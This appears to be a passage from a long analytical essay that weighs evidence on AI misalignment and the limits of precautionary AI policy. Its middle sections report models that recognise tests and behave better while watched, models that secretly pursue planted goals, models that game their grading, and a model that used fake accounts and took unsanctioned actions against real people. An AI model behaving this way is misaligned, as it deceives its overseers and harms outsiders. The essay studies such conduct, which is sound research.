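Suppose someone gives a probability of 0.30 to a model being misaligned. An ordinary conversation goes well with probability 0.90 if the model is misaligned and 0.99 if it is aligned. After one good conversation, the probability of misalignment is

(0.30 × 0.90) / (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.99) = 0.27/0.963 ≈ 0.28.

A harder test has much more effect:

| What the model does | Chance if misaligned | Chance if aligned | Probability of misalignment afterwards |
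|---|---|---|---|
| Behaves well in an ordinary conversation | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.28 |
| Passes a test that a misaligned model fails half the time | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| Passes a test that a misaligned model fails nine times in ten | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| Passes a test that a misaligned model always recognises and fakes | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.30 |

Good behaviour counts for more the harder it would be to fake. Advocates of early preparation can dismiss a chatbot's politeness, but they can't dismiss a model that passes the test in the third row, because evidence must be able to count against their view as well as for it.

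A demanding test can lose its value as evidence if the model recognizes that it is being tested. If a misaligned model recognizes the test in the second row 80% of the time, and then behaves as well as an aligned one, its chance of passing rises from 0.50 to about 0.89. Passing is then no better evidence of alignment than good behavior in an ordinary conversation.

Critics can answer that there have been millions of conversations, not one. If each counted separately, 25 good ones would lower the probability from 0.30 to about 0.04. But a model that can fake one conversation can probably fake the next. Suppose the 0.30 consists of 0.20 for a careless misaligned model, which eventually lets something slip, and 0.10 for a careful one, which never does while anyone might be watching. For simplicity, suppose also that an aligned model never slips. Enough clean conversations rule out the careless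 model, which leaves a probability of

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.70) = 0.125.

A billion more conversations would not lower it any further.

The two sides disagree about the 0.10. The Mechanize founders consider it negligible because nobody has specific evidence that AIs hide malicious motives. That was a strong argument about early chatbots, which were too clumsy to keep up a pretence for long. More capable models would be better at pretending, so a record of good behaviour becomes weaker evidence as AI improves.

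Most conversations also give an AI no opportunity to do serious harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 481 million transcripts, flagged 9.2 million with possible signs of internet access, and confirmed only the four break-ins it already knew about, or one per 2.3 million flagged transcripts. But Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos 5's hacking ability with internet access on and the usual safeguards off, the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. The two counts used different standards of severity, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Millions of harmless conversations are therefore weak evidence of how a model behaves when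 it has the means to do harm.

### Observations that would show alignment to be easy

Advocates could answer the complaint about pretence by naming the good news they would accept. These four results would be hard to fake:

- Models behave as well in tests that they cannot tell from real work as they do in obvious tests.
- Measurements of a model's internal workings agree with its behaviour, and developers have not trained the model to satisfy those measurements.
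- Auditors reliably find faults that other researchers have secretly planted in a model.
- The same results hold for several generations of more capable models, and for teams of models working together.

If a misaligned model had an even chance of producing each result, and the four results were independent, seeing all of them would lower someone's probability of misalignment from 0.30 to about 0.03. An advocate who saw all four and didn't lower their estimate would deserve the critics' complaint. The assumption of independence is doubtful, though, because a model that recognised every test as a test could pass several for that same reason.

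### Conduct in tests that look real

Some of the more encouraging results come from Google. Dragan and Popa report that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. The test result is more reassuring if the model believed the tests were real work. The contents list of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a section on evaluation awareness, meaning a model's recognition that someone is testing it.

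*AutoHoney*, a paper from Google DeepMind, tested models by placing honeypots, which are realistic opportunities to misbehave, in four codebases in actual use. The researchers gave models conflicting goals through instructions or planted documents and watched whether the models would secretly pursue them. Models that realised they were in a test usually schemed less, so a clean result from such a model is weak evidence of alignment. Some models took the bait even though they had recognised the test. Their misconduct is worrying, but it is mildly encouraging for detection, since a careful deceiver would not make that mistake.

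The content of the planted goal hardly mattered. Even a goal as trivial as promoting mechanical pencils led to substantial scheming. But the experiment measured only what models do once they have a conflicting goal. The two sides mainly disagree about how often ordinary training gives models such a goal, which the experiment did not test.

The AISI test is more worrying. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, and newer models behaved better. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the newer models improved because of better training or because they knew they were being tested.

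This is a small example of the pretence problem, and testers could settle it by disguising the test better. Suppose a newer model misbehaves in 2% of runs. Then 43 well-disguised runs should produce about one incident if training explains the improvement, and closer to the original nine if awareness of being tested explains it. Such a disguise is difficult because the most convincing way to imitate the internet is to use the real one, and AISI, for good reason, no longer gives models internet access as standard in these tests.

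Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse. In the four break-ins that Anthropic investigated, the evaluation had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. A model that believes this may attack a real company because it thinks the target is part of the exercise. Sceptics can therefore discount some bad results for the same reason that advocates discount some good ones. One reader of the essay by Barnett and colleagues complained that whenever researchers demonstrate bad behaviour, people dismiss it as a toy example or say that the researchers induced it. More realistic tests would make it harder for either side to discount results in these ways. In November 2026 Anthropic introduced one called Siren, which tempts agents in realistic simulations, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Created a Honeypot To Lure AI Agents Into Misbehaving* (2026).

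### Measurements from inside a model

Researchers who can read a model's internal workings rely less on its outward behaviour. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, published in September 2025, describes an early attempt at this. When researchers suppressed internal patterns associated with recognising that a scenario was artificial, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. It is encouraging that they could find such patterns, but some of the model's good conduct evidently depended on its recognising the test.

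Internal measurements would have to cover more than test recognition. In its review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4, METR (2025) warned that the model could in theory be doing a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the report's evaluations would not make obvious, though METR thought this unlikely. Newer models can solve more hard problems without writing out their reasoning, so testers increasingly need other ways to find out what a model is doing.

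Google's accidental penalty suggests that developers would do better to keep some of these measurements out of training and use them only for checking. If they train a model until an internal measurement stops flagging problems, they may get a safer model or merely one that no longer gets flagged.

### Planted faults

Researchers can measure how good they are at finding faults in a model by planting one. In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to do whatever it believed its graders would rate highly, including things the graders rated highly by mistake. Then they asked four teams who didn't know this objective to investigate the model. Three teams found it. The fourth, which could talk to the model but had no access to its internals or training data, did not.

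This is some of the best evidence that hidden misalignment can be detected. But it comes from only one model, and an objective that researchers planted may be easier to find than one that arose by itself. The fourth team's failure is a problem for anyone who relies on evidence from everyday conversation, because ordinary users have much the same access as that team did.

Anthropic's transcript search offers a rougher measure. It found all four break-ins the company already knew about. A search that misses half of such cases would still find all four about 6% of the time, so this result does not establish that the search is reliable. Claude also did the second stage of the review, and if a fault made one Claude model misbehave, a related model might fail to recognise the result as misbehaviour. The company could test the search by hiding a few hundred fake incidents among the transcripts and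 publishing how many it finds.

### More capable models and larger teams

METR reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments three times over a year of progress. In 2025 Anthropic judged the relevant risk from Claude Opus 4 to be very low but not completely negligible. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, partly because the model's capabilities were limited. In its March review of the Claude Opus 4.6 report, METR (2026) disagreed mainly about how sensitive the alignment tests were, since the model's awareness of being evaluated might have weakened their results.

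In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) again thought the risk was probably low as of July. But their main reason was that the models' capabilities were limited, not that safeguards or alignment training had worked. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review but redacted nothing.

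A critic who cites the low risk as evidence that alignment is easy has therefore misread these reviews. If a model is safe because it cannot do much harm, a more capable successor may not be safe.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) combines several arguments to conclude that severe hidden misalignment is "very unlikely". Experience with earlier models, taken alone, makes it "unlikely", and experience with adversarially designed training makes it "somewhat unlikely". Combining arguments like this is legitimate if they can fail separately. If each of three arguments divides the odds of hidden misalignment by three, someone who starts at 30% ends at 1.6%. But if there is a one-in-ten chance that a misaligned model could hide well enough to make all three worthless, the result is 5.4%. Anthropic lists as limitations that its models may be better at acting covertly than it believes, that they may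 recognise tests more often than it believes, and that their tendencies may change suddenly with scale.

Good conduct by one agent may also not carry over to a group. In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's agents divided up the work although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. Suppose an agent working alone cheats on 2% of tasks. If 50 such agents each do a task, the chance that at least one cheats is 64%, even if none influences another. If agents also copy a teammate that gets away with cheating, many may cheat.

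In this example, the argument from everyday behaviour would rely on the 2% figure, which is accurate for each agent but is little evidence of how the team behaves. A developer who tests agents only one at a time has not tested the teams they plan to run.

On this evidence, none of the four results has arrived. The news on planted faults is the most encouraging.

### Researchers who think alignment looks solvable

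Gyges collects statements by people who have looked at the technical problem and are optimistic. The researcher Beren Millidge calls alignment of current kinds of language-model agents "actually fairly straightforward" and sees a good chance that ordinary research will solve it within ten years. Millidge also argues that values are simpler than the ability to act on the world, and that models learn them almost automatically because people discuss them so much. The blog AI Optimism predicts that AI will remain more controllable than humans for the foreseeable future, because each generation of controllable AIs can help to control the next.

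Gyges picked these statements for their agreement, so they don't show what most researchers think. Hubinger, for example, is much more pessimistic about superintelligence. Since people on both sides know the field well, their opinions mostly cancel out, and their reasons are more useful.

The argument that each generation can control the next depends on errors not building up. If each generation preserved 95% of what its predecessor had right, and nobody corrected the errors, only about 60% would remain after ten generations. People could correct the errors along the way if they could see them.

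Millidge's optimism about alignment supports preparing early. Even an easy problem can need an early start if ordinary research takes up to ten years to solve it, and Lifland and colleagues expect AI to outperform the best human research teams in 2027. Millidge adds that an AI that improves itself will need constant adjustment to stay aligned, however well it starts out, and somebody has to build the tools for that beforehand.

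Gyges does say that it would be more worrying if the technical arguments proved badly wrong, especially for the most advanced systems. Gyges thinks the one most likely to fail is the claim that AI needs too much energy to improve itself rapidly. Many advocates of early preparation have said less than this about what would change their own minds, and the contrast makes it harder to dismiss the charge that they have no such criteria.

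### Whether easy alignment would be enough

Even if an AI were aligned, some of its users would intend harm, and a perfectly obedient model would be more useful to them than an unreliable one. Amodei says that Anthropic has seen worrying results in trials of how much its models help with biology, and has blocked possible attempts to use them for biological weapons.

Developers can train models to refuse such requests, and easy alignment would help them do it. It would also help anyone with a copy of the model retrain it to stop refusing. A company can prevent this by keeping the model on its own servers, but not if it publishes the model for anyone to download.

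Human motives would not make a superintelligence safe either. Barnett and colleagues argue that anyone who would accept superintelligent humans should accept superintelligent AIs that are morally similar to humans. Another reader of their essay replied that a single superintelligent human would also bring a high risk of disaster, simply because that person's preferences would differ from everyone else's. Gyges, who thinks alignment is solvable, has a similar worry on a larger scale, doubting that society can make good collective decisions about AI.

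Suppose someone puts the chance of a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI at 10% and the chance of one caused by people misusing AI at 4%, with no overlap. If alignment proved easy and the first figure fell to 1%, the total would fall from 14% to 5%. Advocates should then drop measures meant to buy time for alignment research. The case for measures against misuse, such as filters, checks on who gets access and protection against theft, would be about as strong as before.

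The case for those measures is also easier to test. People who plan attacks try to hide their intentions too, but they need materials and accomplices, and investigators have long experience of catching them. Companies can also measure how much a model helps novices by running trials like the hypothetical one with 100 volunteers. Whether or not anyone had solved alignment, the case for preparing against this kind of misuse would be much weaker if several generations of models gave novices no more help than the internet does, and if searches that reliably caught planted attempts found almost no real ones.

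## A limiting principle for restrictions

Two people can agree on how likely an AI catastrophe is and still disagree about whether it justifies a reporting rule, a halt to AI development or a requirement that everyone wear a camera. Critics say that the early-preparation argument gives advocates no reason to reject any of these. Their first premise is that advocates can always assign the danger a probability above zero, because the argument doesn't require anyone to observe the danger before acting on it. Their second is that the loss is boundless, because extinction would end everything people value and prevent every future generation. Any probability above zero multiplied by a boundless loss is boundless, so the critics conclude that the argument would justify every measure that reduces the danger at all, however burdensome it is.

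### A cost rule

Earlier, a precaution was worth taking if p × b > c. When the question is whether to act now or later, the benefit b includes only the losses that people could no longer prevent if they waited. The rule becomes: act early if

p × D × s > C,

where p is the probability of the catastrophe, D is the loss it would cause, s is the share of that loss that waiting would make unavoidable, and C is the cost of acting early.

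Suppose p is 1%, D is 10,000 units and s is 5%. The benefit of acting early is 0.01 × 10,000 × 0.05 = 5 units. A measure that costs 1 unit passes and one that costs 50 fails, so the rule does limit what an advocate can justify.

The limit disappears as the loss grows. If the loss is 100,000 units, the measure that costs 50 breaks even, and if the loss is a million, its expected benefit is 500. For any cost, a large enough loss would justify it. If the loss is infinite, every measure that reduces the risk at all is justified, and the rule can't rank these measures because a research grant and a global police state both have an infinite expected benefit.

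Advocates can escape the strict objection by keeping the loss finite, but a finite loss can still justify extensive restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, point out that with billions of lives at stake, even a 1% risk seems to call for drastic steps such as stopping AI development. With eight billion lives and the same 1% and 5%, the expected benefit is four million lives.

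The share s limits the argument more, and people often leave it out. If a measure would work just as well when adopted after the first warning, s is zero and adopting it early has no benefit, however large the loss.

### Pascal's mugging

Nick Bostrom's short philosophical dialogue *Pascal's mugging* (2009) shows how someone can exploit a person who multiplies small probabilities by huge stakes. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him many times over. At first Pascal defends himself well. He gives the mugger perhaps a 1 in 1,000 chance of repaying ten times the money, but a much lower chance of repaying 2,000 times, because he doubts that the man has that much money.

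The mugger then claims to have magical powers. He asks how likely it is that he has them and would use them to keep any promise, however generous. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. The expected gain is 100 happy days, and Pascal values the contents of his wallet at one, so he hands over the wallet.

Pascal gave up his defence when he agreed to a single probability before hearing how much he was being promised. People can make the same mistake about AI if they estimate the probability of extinction and then apply it to a loss that includes everyone who might ever have lived. It is also uncertain whether the future would have held trillions of people, so the larger loss needs a lower probability.

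Bostrom credits the name "Pascal's mugging" to Yudkowsky, whose own case for drastic action relies on a high probability of doom rather than a tiny one. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* objects that people now use the name for any argument with low odds and huge stakes, including arguments about AI. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* suggests one in a million as a cautious boundary, since people routinely pay to reduce risks between one in a thousand and one in a million and consider this prudent. The median estimates in the 2022 tournament, 3% and 0.38%, are thousands of times higher than that boundary.

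But a decision about a measure should depend on the chance that the measure itself prevents a catastrophe, which is p × s. In the example above, that is one in 2,000. If a minor rule would prevent only one catastrophe in 20,000, and the chance of a catastrophe is 1%, the rule has one chance in two million of mattering. An advocate who defends such a rule by pointing to the size of the loss comes close to the mugger's argument, even if the general case for concern about AI risk is far from it.

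A cap on expected loss would stop the mugger. *Loss aversion?* proposes an "Anti-Mugging Axiom", under which probability multiplied by value may never exceed some bound. If the bound is 40 units, no measure that sacrifices 50 units can be justified. But the axiom does not set the bound's size, so whoever sets it decides which measures are allowed.

### Precautionary principles

Environmental regulators have argued about limits for decades in debates over precautionary principles, rules for acting against a possible harm before anyone has proved it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* compares two famous versions. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread statement of 1998 goes further and calls for precautions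 whenever an activity threatens health or the environment.

The philosopher Neil Manson found the same three parts in every version of the precautionary principle: a damage condition, a knowledge condition and a remedy. He named one combination the "catastrophe principle". It demands a remedy whenever a catastrophe is merely possible, which is almost exactly what critics accuse AI safety advocates of believing. Turner and Hartzell (2004) explain in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* that Manson's objection copies a standard reply to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. Many religions promise infinite rewards, as *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* notes, and God might punish people who believe only for the reward. Likewise, a precaution could always lead to catastrophe itself. A halt to AI development, for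 example, might leave people without the cure for some future plague.

This "many catastrophes" objection defeats any argument that relies on possibility alone, but not one that offers better evidence for one catastrophe than for the other. The natural fix is therefore to require some evidence. Turner and Hartzell reply that nobody has said how much. If the requirement is too weak, every risky activity triggers the principle, and if it is too strong, the principle no longer covers the uncertain dangers it was meant for.

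The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that the strongest versions of the principle end up "forbidding inaction, stringent regulation, and everything in between", because every option carries some risk. Anyone who uses such a version to demand a halt to AI must also oppose the halt, since slower medical research is a risk to health. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that most versions apply only to severe harms, and that the harms of acting and of not acting are seldom equal. This is a fair defence, but it requires comparing the two harms, which advocates of a drastic measure do not always do.

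The philosopher Martin Peterson argued on mathematical grounds that any precise version of the precautionary principle is incoherent. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart 2025) re-examines his argument. Peterson's proof assumes that people can list all possible outcomes, rank them and compare their likelihoods. Nobody can do this for advanced AI, so the proof has little bearing on precautions against it.

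In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Daniel Steel turns Sunstein's objection into a two-part test. *Consistency* requires that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution not also count against it. *Efficiency* requires choosing the least costly precaution that meets the first requirement. Steel's example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which the principle cannot justify if no version of it can consistently recommend a preemptive war.

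Under this test, drastic measures need better evidence than mild ones. Suppose an advocate says that any scientifically plausible route to irreversible disaster justifies a remedy. A duty to report accidents passes, because it couldn't plausibly lead to such a disaster itself. A world government that controlled every computer chip plausibly could, so its supporters would need a stricter standard of evidence that the danger from AI meets and the danger from their remedy doesn't.

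Steel's test is probably the most useful of the philosophers' limits, but it does not cap ordinary costs. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, users of the test begin by choosing a safety target. If the target is very demanding, even the cheapest measure that meets it may be ruinous.

### Floors, worst cases and expiry dates

Another possible limit is a probability floor, below which people ignore a danger. A floor of one in a million would stop muggers but hardly affect the AI debate, in which even most sceptics give higher figures. Whether a danger falls below the floor also depends on how people divide it up. A thousand separate routes to disaster, each with a chance of one in two million, would all fall below the floor, although together they amount to about one in 2,000. Steel adds that the contradiction Sunstein found remains whenever the probability of harm from the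 precaution is also above the floor.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner starts from *maximin*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Used everywhere, maximin is absurdly cautious. If one option pays 7 or 6 and another pays 15 or 5, it selects the first to avoid the 5. Gardiner therefore restricts it to cases that meet four conditions, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists roughly as follows:

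- People do not know the probabilities, or have only very insecure estimates of them.
- They care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could have unacceptable outcomes.
- Those outcomes are realistic.

The first and third conditions arguably hold for advanced AI, and the two sides dispute the fourth. The second is the hardest to meet, because people who hope AI will cure their children's diseases care a great deal about what they would lose in a halt. The cautious option also has to guarantee an acceptable minimum, and neither audits nor incident reports can do that.

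Steel objects that Gardiner's conditions make the decision too easy, because almost any sensible rule would recommend a precaution that requires little sacrifice and is sure to prevent a catastrophe. Real disputes involve harder choices. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues instead that a handful of precautionary practices from navigation match people's intuitions better than Gardiner's single rule. Gardiner's conditions still fairly describe when someone may ignore the odds. Advocates of AI restrictions that require large sacrifices do not meet them, so they have to argue about probabilities.

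Reversibility is a more practical limit. The researcher Joel Tickner treats precautionary decisions as provisional steps in a continuing process of learning. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Alan Randall proposes requiring less evidence for a remedy that is likely to produce more evidence. That favours incident reporting because it produces evidence, which is also why Casper and colleagues favour such rules.

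An expiry date also reduces the amount at stake. If a restriction sacrifices 3 units of benefit a year, 3 units are at stake if it lapses after one year and 30 if it lasts for ten. But if supporters don't have to show that the danger has been observed, they can make a temporary rule permanent by giving the same reason for renewal every year. The date only limits the restriction if renewal requires something new, such as test results that supporters specified when they first proposed the restriction. Some measures are also much easier to end on paper than in practice, because they create agencies, equipment and powers that somebody will want to keep.

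### Five proposals compared

The objections from Manson and Sunstein suggest a correction to the cost rule. If a measure adds q to the chance of an equally bad catastrophe, it passes only if

p × D × s > C + q × D.

The table applies this to five proposals, with D still at 10,000 units. All the figures are invented. Each stricter measure replaces the milder ones and includes their benefits.

| Measure | Share of loss that waiting makes unavoidable (s) | Ordinary cost (C) | Added chance of catastrophe (q) | Better than nothing if p is above | Better than the measure above it if p is above |
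|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | 2% | 0.1 | 0 | 0.05% | – |
| Independent audits | 5% | 1 | 0 | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Licensing of the largest models | 10% | 10 | 0.02% | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| A halt to frontier training | 20% | 50 | 0.2% | 3.5% | 5.8% |
| Worldwide surveillance | 50% | 500 | 5% | 20% | 31% |

On these figures, someone who accepts the superforecasters' 0.38% should support reporting and audits and oppose the rest. At the AI experts' 3%, licensing is the best choice. Hubinger's 10% would justify a halt. At 25%, worldwide surveillance would be better than doing nothing, but a halt would be better still. Supporters of a drastic measure therefore have to show that it is better than the next mildest measure, not just better than doing nothing.

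Different assumptions would change every threshold, but the reasons some measures pass more easily than others would mostly still hold. Incident reporting is cheap, easy to repeal and useful even if AI never threatens anyone's survival, since it would help companies and their customers learn from break-ins like those of 2026. Audits pass, assuming auditors can find serious faults and keep what they see secure.

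Licensing requires more, because a regulator has to be able to tell a dangerous model from a safe one. If it can't, s is close to zero and the licence adds paperwork but little safety. A halt passes only if the danger is fairly likely, the main developers all stop, and people use the time to build safeguards they could not have built otherwise.

### Worldwide surveillance

Surveillance is on the list because Bostrom, a well-known philosopher, has described it as a precaution, using an argument with the same form as the one for early preparation. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, or grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

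As an example, he imagines that physicists in the 1930s had discovered how to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Someone would always be willing to use it, and no government could remove the ingredients from circulation. He hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, police cannot reliably stop individuals, no global body can reliably solve conflicts between states, and people's motives vary so widely that a few people want mass destruction. By devastation he means harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or world GDP falling by more than half for over a decade.

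His most extreme illustration is the "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI software analyzes the recordings, and officers intervene if the software detects preparations for an attack. He calculates that at about $140 per person per year, the system would cost less than 1% of world GDP.

Bostrom then considers waiting to build the system until a black ball appears. It would take many years to build, whereas an easy method of mass destruction might spread within hours or days of its publication. In the terms used earlier, L is many years and W could be a few hours. He concludes that the system might have to exist beforehand, perhaps on standby. Critics are therefore right that the timing argument alone does not rule out building even this system in advance.

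But Bostrom does not recommend building it. He calls his argument a *pro tanto* reason, meaning that it counts in favour of something but other reasons may outweigh it, and he leaves the overall judgement open. A forum essay against his view, *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, drew a complaint that it had missed this, and its author conceded that some of the wording was sloppy. Bostrom also says the reason's strength is roughly proportional to the probability that his hypothesis is true, which is how p works in the cost rule. He thinks it might be prudent to begin with limited steps, such as background checks in some biology laboratories and better tracking of dangerous materials.

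Surveillance is also poorly suited to the AI danger that most advocates describe. Bostrom's tags are meant to stop individuals and small groups, but few organisations can afford to train frontier models. The tags fail Steel's efficiency requirement because inspectors could watch those organisations' data centres at a tiny fraction of the cost of watching eight billion people. Bostrom doubts that domestic surveillance would help much in a race between states, and he lists AI among the technologies that might cause such a race. The case for watching everyone would become much stronger if people could build catastrophically dangerous AI on ordinary computers.

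He also argues for acting early because a careful system designed in calm times might prevent a worse one designed in panic. He thinks that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would accept jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. This is plausible, but it is a better argument for modest AI rules than for the Panopticon, because a government that already has incident reports and trained inspectors has other options in an emergency.

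### The political objections

Adam Thierer's *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023), a study for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that precaution should not be the default for AI. He objects to proposals that would treat AI systems as unlawful until their developers prove them harmless. The losses from such rules are easy to overlook because they are largely products never sold, jobs never created and lessons never learned from trial and error. He cites historians who blame regulation for ending that kind of learning in nuclear power, nanotechnology and advanced aviation.

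These costs belong in C, so an advocate who leaves them out has not applied the cost rule. The argument for trial and error holds only for systems whose errors people would survive.

Thierer also thinks that global bans and pauses are futile, since many countries would never give up abilities that their adversaries are developing. If he is right, a halt would achieve less. For example, if half-hearted participation cut its share s from 20% to 5%, the probability of catastrophe needed to justify it would rise from 3.5% to 14%. Bostrom also gives evidence that states cooperate badly, noting that decades of effort during and after the Cold War produced only limited nuclear disarmament. He concludes that work on agreements has to begin early, while Thierer favors constant communication, informal standards and national readiness. Slow diplomacy makes L longer, which supports Bostrom, but starting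 early would not help if diplomacy would never succeed.

Thierer accepts a limit on his own principle. He allows that precaution may be right for particular uses of AI that pose serious risks, such as pervasive automated policing with facial recognition. He also rejects mass surveillance as a way of controlling AI, so he at least avoids the difficulty of reconciling a precautionary rule against surveillance with a precautionary case for it.

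Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that estimates of extinction risk are reliable, but they also object on grounds of legitimacy. They argue that in a liberal democracy, the state should not restrict freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". A government that limits what people may do owes them a justification, which must be stronger when the burdens are large and fall on some people more than others. Their example is a ban on publishing powerful models for anyone to download. Companies and researchers who benefit from open models would have to give them up because of a risk they have good reason to doubt. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and are "helpful even if the risk is negligible."

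This is a strict limiting principle. Incident reporting and most audits would pass because they also help against fraud, hacking and ordinary faults. Licensing would pass only if those benefits covered its cost. A halt to frontier training would almost certainly fail.

The principle may be too strict. It would rule out a cheap safeguard that helps only against extinction, even if the chance of extinction were 3%, because the safeguard would be useless if the risk were negligible. Reasonable people also disagree about whether building superintelligence is safe, and those who think it isn't have not consented to the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that state coercion needs a special justification that a private company's research does not. But governments routinely restrict private activities that endanger other people, so the disagreement is still about how much evidence of danger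 they need.

One reader of the essay replied more simply that if nobody can estimate existential risk reliably, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor know that restrictions on AI development would probably increase it. The reader accepted that policies should be helpful if the risk is negligible, but suggested that they should also be helpful if it is high. A government could meet both demands by adopting reporting and audits now and making an if-then commitment to stricter measures.

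### When the precaution is the catastrophe

Some opponents of drastic measures agree that the stakes are enormous, but see this as a reason to oppose the measures. In *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, the blogger thedavidsj applies this argument to proposals to control the world's supply of computing power. Whoever ran such a system would have great power and might use it to create a permanent authoritarian society, which could be worse than extinction if it included vast suffering.

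thedavidsj, who played a leading role in advising the US government on export controls for AI chips, rejects the comparison that supporters of restrictions often make between these chips and uranium, which governments already control. Large quantities of uranium have two main uses, bombs and electricity, and inspectors can prevent the first without monitoring everyone who uses electricity. AI chips have many legitimate uses. After months of searching for a technical method that would block only dangerous uses and preserve other users' privacy, thedavidsj concluded that there probably isn't one.

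This reply provides a limit even when the loss is boundless. Dividing both sides of the corrected cost rule by D gives

p × s > C/D + q.

As D grows, C/D shrinks towards zero and the condition becomes p × s > q, so a measure passes only if it removes more risk of catastrophe than it adds. With the invented figures in the table and a 1% chance of catastrophe, licensing removes 0.1 percentage points of risk and adds 0.02, so it passes. A halt removes 0.2 and adds 0.2, so it only breaks even. Worldwide surveillance removes 0.5 and adds 5, so it fails however large the loss is.

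The limit is incomplete, because a measure that adds no risk of catastrophe would pass at any price. An advocate could demand half the world's income for audits. Spending that much would presumably add risk by causing famines and wars. But for smaller sums, we can limit the price only by treating the loss from a catastrophe as finite.

Nobody has observed a permanent world tyranny either, so q is open to the same abuse as p. A critic who says that any AI rule *might* lead to totalitarianism is relying on mere possibility, and could use the same argument against a duty to report accidents as easily as against a world police force. We have better evidence about the early stages of tyranny, since many governments have abused surveillance and emergency powers. thedavidsj argues in proportion to that evidence, opposing control of all computing power but accepting some export controls and rules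 that make chip sellers check who their customers are. Those who want stronger restrictions, such as an enforced halt, would need to say who could order them, who could end them, and what would stop those people from using them for other purposes.

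## Precautions against catastrophes never observed

Nobody has seen AI cause a catastrophe, and some critics of early preparation treat this as a reason to wait. Advocates reply that societies already guard against disasters nobody has seen. Governments pay astronomers to search for asteroids that could devastate a continent, and biologists have asked one another not to build a kind of bacterium that does not exist. Whether the reply works depends on whether people's reasons for accepting those precautions also apply to AI.

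### Asteroids

A large enough asteroid could throw up so much dust that plants could no longer photosynthesise. To find out how often objects at least 140 metres across hit the Earth, Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, simulated the paths of five million of them over 150 years. Three hit the Earth, so the chance per object per year is

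3 / (5,000,000 × 150) = 4 × 10⁻⁹.

About 22,800 such objects probably exist, which gives a chance of impact of about 9 × 10⁻⁵ a year, or one every 11,000 years on average. Most of these impacts would devastate a region, not the whole world.

In the 1990s, the US Congress told NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least a kilometre wide, and NASA did, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA's Asteroid-Hunting Telescope on Track for 2027 Launch* (2025). In 2005 Congress set the same target for objects at least 140 metres wide, with a deadline of 2020. NASA missed the deadline and had found only about 45% by April 2025, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). The search programme had a budget of $41 million that year, and a new space telescope for finding these objects will cost about $1.6 billion.

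NASA has also tested a safeguard against asteroid impacts. In September 2022 it crashed a spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one. The impact changed Dimorphos's orbital period by 33 minutes. The Planetary Society's *Cost of the Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) mission* puts the total at $324.5 million. In November 2026 a European probe arrived to inspect the damage and found a crater the size of a stadium, according to ESA's *Hera reveals stadium-sized asteroid crater from spacecraft impact* (2026). Dimorphos was never a threat, but NASA tested the method because deflecting an asteroid takes years to decades of notice. This is the simplest form of the argument for preparing early.

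The search also has a natural end, because the remaining risk shrinks each time astronomers find an asteroid and calculate that it will miss. Nugent and colleagues note that none of the objects found so far has a meaningful chance of hitting the Earth, and that accounting for this would lower their estimate by 38% to 55%.

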